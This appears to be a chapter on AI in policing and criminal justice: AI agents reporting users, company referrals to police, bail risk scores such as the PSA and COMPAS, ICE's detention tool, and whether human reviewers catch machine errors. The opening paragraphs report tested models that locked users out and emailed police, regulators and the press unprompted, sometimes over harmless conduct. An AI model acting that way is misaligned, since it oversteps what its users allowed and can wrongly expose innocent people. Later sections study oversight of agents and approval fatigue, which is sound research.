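Police choose to use all the tools described so far, but a general-purpose AI agent may find evidence of a crime while working for someone else. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described its tests of a new model, Claude Opus 4, in a document called a system card. In some simulated scenarios, the model had access to a company's files and email, found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and had instructions to "take initiative" or act boldly. It frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press. In one scenario, it emailed US regulators about faked drug trial results. Anthropic said that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and advised against giving such instructions in ethically doubtful situations.

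Later tests found similar behaviour in models from other companies. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues placed models in a range of invented misconduct cases. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when it had a more complex task or more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Whether a model reports its user can therefore depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on what the user has done.

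Some models also tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as a company putting clean water into the sea, in trials Anthropic described when it released Petri, an automated tool for testing models, in October 2025. In its constitution for Claude, dated January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. The company's reasons are that the model's judgement isn't good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

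### When the company calls the police

AI companies can also report users, and employees make the decision. American law requires online providers that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house. Companies largely write their own rules for reporting threats of violence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems send conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy.

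OpenAI changed its criteria for reporting users to the police after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which eight people and the attacker died. The company had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided there was no credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would no longer expect a user to have named a target, a method and a time before reporting them. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria.

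The Tumbler Ridge attack is the strongest argument for reporting. The company had seen a warning sign months earlier, and police might have acted on it, particularly if they had other information about the person. Many American states already require therapists to warn people whom a patient seriously threatens, and it is hard to see why a company that reads an equally specific threat should not report it.

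The main objection is that real threats are rare among so many users. Suppose that 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a system flags 90 of them along with one in every 100,000 of the others. The company would get 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Reviewers can remove many of the false alerts, but they may struggle to tell a novelist or an angry teenager from a killer by reading a chat. A mistaken referral may bring armed police to someone's door, and people who fear being reported may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could persuade them to seek help.

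Loosening the criteria catches more attackers but also reports more innocent people, as lowering the threshold does in face recognition. OpenAI's new rule may be justified, but judging it would require knowing how many users the company refers and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

The case for letting an agent contact the police on its own is weaker. A company's reviewer can look at the account's history, ask a colleague and answer to a court for the decision. An agent may see only a few files, and anyone able to plant a forged document among them could trick the agent into sending the police after an innocent person. An agent that finds evidence of fraud could instead stop work and alert a person its operator has named in advance. That fails if the named person is the fraudster, so the operator would also need to name someone the first person doesn't control.

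## Risk scores and the decision to hold someone

After an arrest, an official has to decide whether to hold the person until the case is over. In an American criminal court, a judge usually decides this at a short first hearing. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, order detention, or set cash bail, which the defendant loses if he misses court. Many courts give the judge a risk score as guidance, and the immigration agency ICE has used one for people it wants to deport. Most of these scores are far simpler than a face recognition program, and a clerk could calculate some of them on paper.

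### How past cases become a score

Developers build a risk score from records of people whom courts released in the past. The records show what the court knew at the time, such as each person's age and convictions, and what the person did next. The developers choose an outcome to predict, usually a missed court date or a new arrest, and look for the facts that best predict it. They then give each fact points according to how strongly it predicts the outcome.

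The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American tool, came out of this process. Arnold Ventures (2013), the foundation behind it, reported that researchers had chosen nine factors, mostly about criminal history. Four of them are used to score the chance of missing court. A defendant gets one point for another open charge, one for an earlier conviction and one for missing court more than two years ago. Missing court once in the past two years adds two points, and missing it more than once adds four. Someone with an open charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing gets four of seven possible points, which the tool converts to a 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. The PSA also scores the chance of a new arrest and flags a raised chance of violence.

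Courts then use a table called a decision-making framework to turn each combination of scores into a recommendation, such as release, release with monitoring or cash bail. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to the PSA. The same defendant could be recommended for release in one county and for bail in another.

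The records lack information that no formula can recover. A missed court date may mean that the defendant fled or that his bus was late, but both count the same in the score. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on where police patrol. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

### Where to draw the line

Even people with the highest risk scores usually come to court. In Kentucky, 79 per cent of people released before trial appeared, as did 63 per cent of those with the highest risk of not appearing, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. If judges had jailed everyone in that highest-risk group, they would have held 63 people who would have appeared for every 37 who would not.

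Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that p is the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, and that releasing someone who does so is r times as bad as jailing someone who would not have. Jailing does less harm on average when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as:

p > 1 / (1 + r)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that releasing an offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as jailing a harmless person. The cut-off for jailing someone is a 28 per cent chance of offending if the ratio is 2.6, and 6 per cent if it is 15. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance of offending would therefore be released under the first ratio and jailed under the second. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing an offender would set the cut-off at 67 per cent.

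Past cases can help estimate p, but they can't determine what r should be. Choosing a cut-off means choosing how many harmless people to jail for each crime prevented, which is a policy decision even when a statistician makes it.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe. Its reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among those who had not reoffended, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who had, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

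Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group reoffended.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reanalysed 6,150 of the Broward cases and showed that the two findings go together. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows why:

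| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Other people rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Share of harmless people rated high risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

In both groups, 60 per cent of reoffenders are rated high-risk, and 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk reoffend. But group A has more high-risk ratings, and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly rated high-risk.

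Chouldechova expresses this relationship in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score rates high risk.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that are right, or in other words the score's precision.
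- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.

The derivation starts with the correct high-risk ratings, which make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings' share of the group by the harmless share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, a base rate of 50 per cent gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent, and a base rate of 30 per cent gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17 per cent.

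In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With the same PPV and FNR as in the example, those base rates would produce false positive rates of 42 and 26 per cent. The difference in base rates could therefore account for much of the gap ProPublica found. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. To bring group A's rate down to 17 per cent while keeping 60 per cent of its high-risk ratings correct, the score would have to miss 74 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. A court could instead set a higher cut-off for group A, but then it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Some critics said ProPublica's cut-off of 4 out of 10 was too low and suggested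 7, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at 7.

The equation doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. A judge who relies on the score needs a high-risk rating to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, which is Northpointe's test. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about his chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, which ProPublica measured. ProPublica's measure seems more important when a high score leads to jail, because people who would not reoffend are then jailed more often if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If a high score led only to an offer of treatment, the same imbalance would do them much less harm. Heavier policing of one group may also inflate its base rate.

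Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the PSA, lists a study from Fulton County, Georgia, in which people with higher scores missed court or were rearrested more often. The researchers found no evidence that the scores overstated the risk for people of colour. This supports the score's accuracy, but the test is close to Northpointe's, and a score can pass it while wrongly rating people in one group as high-risk far more often than people in another.

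### What scores could do in New York

The strongest argument for using risk scores comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) simulation of bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model to predict who would miss court, then calculated what would happen if the city jailed people in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, missed court appearances would fall by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent, or the city could jail 18.5 to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

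Nobody knows whether the people who were jailed would have missed court if released, so the researchers compared lenient and strict judges. New York assigned cases to judges almost at random, which meant that both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, use the model to pick the 10 riskiest for jail, and count how many of those 10 missed court, which is known because the lenient judge released them all. By this method, strict judges using the model could have prevented just as many missed appearances while jailing only 48 per cent as many extra people. The low ends of the ranges in the previous paragraph are worst cases, which assume that everyone the judges jailed would have missed court.

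The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary of the study, notes that the simulation covered only release or detention, not judges' decisions about whether to set bail or how much. A judge may also have had goals other than preventing missed appearances, or may have known something that was not in the data.

UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data using a method from the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both possibilities. Rambachan asked whether each judge's decisions could be explained by accurate predictions and any consistent set of preferences. Courthouse News Service reports that he examined 758,027 decisions and found no such explanation for at least 32 per cent of the judges. Many New York judges were therefore making predictable mistakes, but this doesn't show that they would make fewer if they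 were given a risk score.

### What happened when judges got them

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported by The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

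The law had a smaller effect on the number of people in jail, because many defendants released without bail conditions would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found only a small increase in releases, along with more missed court dates and more crime by people awaiting trial. It found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences between regions.

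The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the PSA, reported much better results in Kentucky. Its *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) claimed that after the state switched to the PSA in July 2013, crime among released defendants fell by close to 15 per cent while the share of people released rose. But six months is too short to show whether judges would keep following the scores, and Stevenson's results suggest they didn't.

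*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which makes it easier to separate the effect of risk scores from other changes. Court staff numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA risk scores. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family. Seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The trial found weak evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

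*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, was less favourable to the PSA. It compared the judge's decisions without the PSA, the judge's decisions with it, and the decisions that would have resulted from following the PSA alone. A correct decision meant requiring cash bail only from people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. The PSA did not make the judge more accurate, and following it alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The PSA also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

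These results are consistent with the New York simulation. The simulated court followed the model every time, while a real judge can ignore the PSA, and many in Kentucky did. The New York model could also combine many details of a case, while the PSA adds up nine factors that an experienced judge may already have considered. The Dane County trial covered one county with few judges, so the PSA may work better elsewhere. A different table of recommendations might also help, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used data from the trial to look for better scoring rules that were just as easy to understand.

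A trial's results also may not hold if every case has a score. In Dane County the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so what they learned from it in one case might have affected their decision in the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and found that these responses can change the measured effect. A judge who sees a score every day may come to trust it more than judges did in the trial, or may stop reading it.

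### Are judges any better?

Supporters of risk scores point out that judges are also inconsistent and biased, and the evidence supports this. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that a defendant's demeanour may sway a judge and that decisions may vary between courtrooms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the same score for the same facts, and its scoring rules are public.

A score doesn't remove a judge's bias if the judge can interpret it freely. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes research from 2019 in which judges took a rating of "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Making scores binding would stop judges from interpreting them unequally, but it would also stop them from correcting a wrong score, and in Dane County the judge alone did better than the PSA alone.

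Risk scores should still be compared with judges' own assessments, because a court without a score has to rely on those. On the present evidence, a good model could probably outperform many judges at predicting missed court dates, but the PSA has not been shown to improve their decisions. Consistency is also less desirable when the rule is bad. A harsh setting in shared software affects everyone it scores, as happened with ICE's tool, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before him and can be compared with more lenient colleagues.

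### How ICE's tool stopped recommending release

Deportation is a civil process, and for many of the people ICE arrests, the law lets its officers choose between detention and release, with or without a bond. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication to show how the Risk Classification Assessment worked. ICE had used this automated tool since 2012 to recommend what to do with each person. It rated how dangerous people were and how likely they were to flee.

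The tool could originally recommend detention without bond, release on bond or release on a promise to appear, or it could refer the case to a supervisor. According to a 2020 lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* says that ICE offices used the tool nationwide, and that ICE had also changed it to automatically rate many people high-risk, however long they had lived in the country.

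These changes became public because the NYCLU sued ICE for its records. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, analysed the data for ICE's New York office. Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the judge's opinion of May 2020 in the case now called *Velesaca v. Decker*, sets out what he found:

| New York decisions | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
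|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | under 2% |
| Everyone: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low-risk people: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low-risk people: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Low-risk people: held without bond | 53% (465 of 874) | 96% (310 of 322) |

The low-risk people in the table are those the tool rated as unlikely to flee and of little danger. The tool still gave some people that rating after June 2017, but ICE held almost all of them. The rule that turned a rating into a recommendation had changed. In a criminal court's system, local officials choose the equivalent rule openly.

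ICE denied having a policy against release. It said that a supervisor made the final decision in every case, and that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charge. Judge Alvin Hellerstein wrote that ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data strongly showed. He reasoned that criminal histories could explain the fall in releases only if the share of arrested people with such histories had jumped around 2017, and the records showed that arrests of people with no criminal background had risen.

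The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the software, because the lawsuit alleged that the New York office adopted its no-release policy at about the same time as the 2017 change. Officers could also always overrule the tool, and they had held more than half of low-risk people even when it could recommend release. But the change did make detention easier, because officers no longer had to explain why they had rejected advice to release someone, and those who favored release no longer had a recommendation to support them.

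The software change also avoided the procedure that an open change of policy might have required. ICE accepted that the law required an individual decision for each person, and did not claim that a blanket refusal to release people would be lawful. In Hellerstein's view, such a policy would at least have needed formal rule-making, but ICE changed the settings without announcing a proposed rule or inviting public comment, as that process requires.

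On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop applying stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE appealed but withdrew the appeal in October, and in December the plaintiffs asked him to enforce the order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The two sides settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order* (2022), ICE agreed that it must make an individual decision about each person the settlement covered. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE also agreed to train its officers, record their reasons and provide quarterly figures. ICE promised not to adopt a blanket policy against release, but it did not have to release a set number of people.

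The figures were worse between March 2022 and February 2025, when the office released 0.8 per cent of people and set bond for 0.4 per cent, Newsday reports. On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaking the settlement and ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says that he also extended the monitoring of ICE by a day for every day that it failed to comply. An officer can fill in a form for each person and still detain everyone, and Anne Venhuizen, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear".

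In May 2026, in another New York case, ICE defended its detention of a man named Nazarenko by filing a custody form on which the agency's reasons for considering him dangerous were blacked out. Judge Sanket Bulsara ordered the government to show him the reasons. Its lawyers then filed the full form but asked him to keep it from the public. He refused, and in the same ruling called ICE's attempt to hide its reasons from the court "repugnant to the rule of law", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *ICE Expected the Court to Accept … [Its] Basis for Detaining Petitioner* (2026).

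ICE has since claimed much broader power to detain people, under a 2025 policy that treats detention as mandatory for many immigrants who could previously have asked for bond. The agency made a record 491,000 arrests in fiscal year 2026, according to Lartey (2026), in *From Courthouse Arrests to ‘Re-Detentions,’ ICE’s Tactics Test Legal Limits*. Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy, but the Supreme Court may have the final say, as Villagran (2026) reported in September in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*. If the Court upholds the policy, a low risk score won't help the people it covers, because ICE officers won't be deciding whether to release them.

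## Whether human review catches the errors

ICE told the court in New York that a supervisor made the final decision in every detention case. Police forces give a similar assurance about face matches and AI-drafted reports. But to correct a machine, a reviewer needs evidence that didn't come from it, and the time and skill to judge that evidence. The reviewer also needs the power to reject the machine's result without fear of punishment.

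Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, makes it harder for human reviewers to catch errors. It can lead an officer to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because a program rated the danger as low. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, a 2018 paper on border control, describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. They made more mistakes when the label was wrong, even though they could see both faces.

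### Passport staff and face-search results

The Australian Passport Office searches its database for each applicant's face, in case the person already has a passport under another name. The software returns the eight most similar photographs, and a member of staff decides whether any of them shows the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave this task to 24 of the office's review staff, 7 of its specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Each person saw 180 sets of photographs, for up to 18 seconds per set. Half the sets included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only lookalikes.

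The review staff answered correctly 48.1 per cent of the time, the untrained people 47.6 per cent, and the facial examiners 69.1 per cent. Someone who always answered "none of them" would have scored 50 per cent but caught no frauds.

The review staff had worked there for eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual scores among the passport officers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. The examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but they less often picked the wrong person, which is the mistake that can put an innocent person in jail.

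The software in this experiment is out of date, and current programs put the right person on the list more often. The reviewer's task has changed less, because reviewers still have to compare a stranger's face with its closest lookalikes in a huge database. A detective can take longer than 18 seconds, which should help. But half the lists in the test contained a correct match, while one estimate puts fraudulent passport applications at 1 in 400. People tend to overlook what they rarely see.

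More recent evidence from police work also suggests that reviewers let errors through. In the blind test of Draft One, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports less accurate than ordinary ones but approved them just as often.

### What officers believed in London

London's Metropolitan Police let two academics, Fussey and Murray, watch six trials of live face recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. Officers in a control room compared each alert with the watchlist photograph and decided whether colleagues should stop the person. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and believed 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 8 were the right person and 14 were not.

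Leaving aside the four people who got away, the review raised the share of correct matches from 8 in 38 (21 per cent) to 8 in 22 (36 per cent), if all 16 rejections were correct. But 14 of the 22 people officers stopped were still the wrong people.

The reviewers could reject alerts but did not reject any until midway through the third trial. One briefing officer had told them that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded", while others stressed the importance of human judgement. Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". At Romford, the policy was to make the stop when officers in the control van disagreed about a match.

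Officers in the street also received alerts on handheld devices, which displayed even matches that scored below the system's threshold. At least five times in the final trial, these officers decided on their own to stop someone, mostly while colleagues in the van were still deliberating. They stopped the right person twice and the wrong person three times.

Officers could also be wrong to reject a match. In Soho, one officer decided that a match was not credible because the two faces seemed to differ in age. His colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be wanted.

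Some errors were impossible to see in the photographs. The system correctly recognised one man in Romford, but the courts had already dealt with his case and he was no longer wanted. Officers discovered this only when they stopped him.

The accuracy figures from these trials are out of date. In Western Australia's 2026 trial, only 9 of 292 alerts were wrong. More accurate software means fewer wrongful stops, but it also gives reviewers less practice at spotting mistakes. An officer who approved every alert in that trial would have been right 97 per cent of the time and would have had little reason to doubt the system.

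### VioGén and the women rated low-risk

Police in most of Spain use a program called VioGén to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews her and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The program then rates the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. An extreme rating can lead to 24-hour police surveillance, while a low one mostly leads to follow-up calls.

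Officers can overrule the rating but accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure, citing a report by Eticas, an algorithm auditor that had only limited data.

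Careful officers would accept most of the ratings if most were right, so a 95 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers accept them without thinking. What later happened to women with negligible or low ratings is more informative. About 8 per cent of those rated negligible and 14 per cent of those rated low later reported further harm. Judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 gave the ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of these women had a negligible or low rating.

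The score is still informative. About 83 per cent of active cases have one of the lower ratings, compared with 56 per cent of the women killed. If the 83 per cent also held in earlier years, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others. The true difference in danger may have been larger, since police gave the women with higher ratings more protection. Most of the women killed had lower ratings because far more women had those ratings.

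Spain's Interior Ministry objects to judging the program by homicides, because some took place more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. It says about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women who have reported violence since 2007 were later killed, and repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases. Other changes in policing may have contributed to that fall.

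An officer may have little to check a rating against, as Lobna Hemid's case shows. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams but told the newspaper that police never interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The officer had answered the program's questions using that interview, so rereading the answers was unlikely to reveal what Hemid had left out. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened to tell police everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her.

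The rating also influences people who never met the victim. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 court ruling, probably about the same case, which held the Interior Ministry responsible for inadequate protection. The program had rated the risk "low" in that case, and officers made the error worse by reducing the rating to the bottom level without further enquiries.

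Other judges rely less on the score. One told the BBC that VioGén is "far from the only" thing she considers, and that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low ratings (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which came into use in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model has no negligible rating. Officers therefore can't lower a woman's rating to that level, but the 95 per cent figure comes from the old system and doesn't measure how often they overrule the new one.

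### When review becomes a signature

Reviewers also need time, and the amount they have depends on how many alerts arrive:

minutes available per alert = 60 × number of reviewers ÷ alerts per hour

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, enough to phone an employer or look up a second record. One reviewer who does nothing else can check six alerts an hour:

| Alerts per hour | Minutes available for each | Share one reviewer can check properly |
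|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 100% |
| 30 | 2 | 20% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 5% |

A reviewer who gets 30 alerts an hour can leave most of them unchecked or spend two minutes on each, which may be enough to compare two photographs again. If he gets 120, he can do little more than click "approve". Review becomes a formality once he no longer has time to look up any fact that the machine didn't supply. This can't be detected from the records, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone checked the alert.

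Alerts can also bunch together even when the average workload is manageable. If six alerts an hour arrive at random and each takes five minutes to check, the reviewer is busy only half the time on average, but there is a 39 per cent chance that another alert will arrive while he is checking one. At Romford, staff in the control van could not handle two alerts that came a minute apart. People also get worse at noticing that two faces differ as they tire over a long session, and when they are under time pressure.

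Officers' workloads vary greatly. Western Australia's cameras averaged about three alerts per deployment, so officers had time to check them. In parts of Spain, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer who spent a 40-hour week on nothing else would have less than 24 minutes for each woman.

Human reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. The detective who arrested Robert Dillon had more than seven months between the face match and the warrant application, but he did not pursue the evidence in Dillon's favour.

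### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He cites evidence that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He argues that requiring review therefore makes a faulty tool look safe without fixing it, and helps an agency justify using it. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that their proposed form of oversight works.

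ICE's defence of its risk tool fits this argument well, since supervisors had the final say and the New York office still detained almost everyone. But the evidence doesn't support abandoning review. London's officers rejected 16 alerts that might otherwise have led to stops, and in Dane County the judge's own bail decisions were generally better than following the risk score alone. Green's demand for evidence is easier to defend, because it would let an agency keep a human check that has been shown to work.

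In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) focuses on how AI affects police responsibility. Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce ignorance. Vagle argues that officers can't see how an AI tool reached its answer, and that a single confident answer discourages them from looking for others. Automation bias then leads to "cognitive surrender", in which officers stop using their own judgement. Language models may encourage this by agreeing with whatever the user already believes. When the answer is wrong, the department can blame the software, which cannot be held responsible, a problem Vagle calls an "accountability sink".

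His main example is Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother whom police jailed over bank frauds in North Dakota. Her case supports his point about deference but is weaker evidence that the software's secrecy was to blame. Police in Fargo and West Fargo had the same match from the same program, but only Fargo acted on it. Neither department needed to understand the program to ask for her bank records. Courts may also refuse to let officers shift the blame, as Judge Meredith did when he allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit to proceed.

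### Reviewing an AI agent

A face match gives a reviewer one result to accept or reject, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps. If an agent opened 600 documents an hour in a case file, a detective watching it would have six seconds for each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop reading the requests. It also argues that using agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. A detective who no longer reads case files may become worse at noticing what a summary has left out.

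This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from software development and other office work rather than policing. It recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice without the AI. Each measure uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that step-by-step review cannot work for agents that act over long periods. Approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern may reveal harm too late. They propose setting rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask, then inspecting its work and improving the rules. A police force could let an agent search its own files freely but require an officer's approval before it contacted a witness or added someone to a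 list of suspects. The officer would have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but could still approve a false lead if the agent supplied all the evidence for it.

### Checks that reduce error

Using more skilled reviewers helps. The facial examiners' lead of 21 percentage points over ordinary passport staff is large, although there were only seven of them and they still got almost a third of the answers wrong. The experiment can't show whether their lead came from training or natural ability. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that some officers were very accurate, but that accuracy was unrelated to training or length of experience. Testing people before giving them the job may therefore be more effective than relying on years of service.

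A second reviewer can help if he decides without knowing the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30 per cent of false matches, and that their errors are independent. If both must accept a match before police act, only 9 per cent of false matches get through. If either one's approval is enough, as in the Romford van, 51 per cent get through, which is worse than with one reviewer. Requiring agreement also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 80 per cent of them, both will recognise only 64 per cent. In practice, reviewers' errors are not independent, since the same resemblance can fool them both.

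Experiments support having reviewers judge separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that averaging several examiners' separate answers was substantially more accurate than relying on one. Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners and found that an independent second examination would have caught every false identification. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some face matches, which will help most if the second doesn't see the first one's answer. A lone reviewer can also judge separately from the AI. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted in the VioGén investigation, suggests that people state their own decision "before seeing what the AI thinks".

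The London trials provide good evidence that corroboration catches errors officers miss when they compare photographs. Police discovered that matches the officers had accepted were false by checking identity documents or fingerprints, but only after stopping 14 people. A detective with a name from a database search can often check work or bank records before making an arrest. Detroit's rule against relying only on a match and a line-up encourages such checks.

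Agencies can also measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes. White, Dunn and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work, and a police force could do the same with known false matches. Axon's Draft One has a related safeguard that plants nonsense in a draft report to make the officer read it, but the ACLU says that such safeguards are of doubtful use and often aren't switched on. Because nonsense is easy to spot, a plausible false match would be a better test, provided that the system revealed it as a test before anyone acted on it.

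## What the law lets a machine decide

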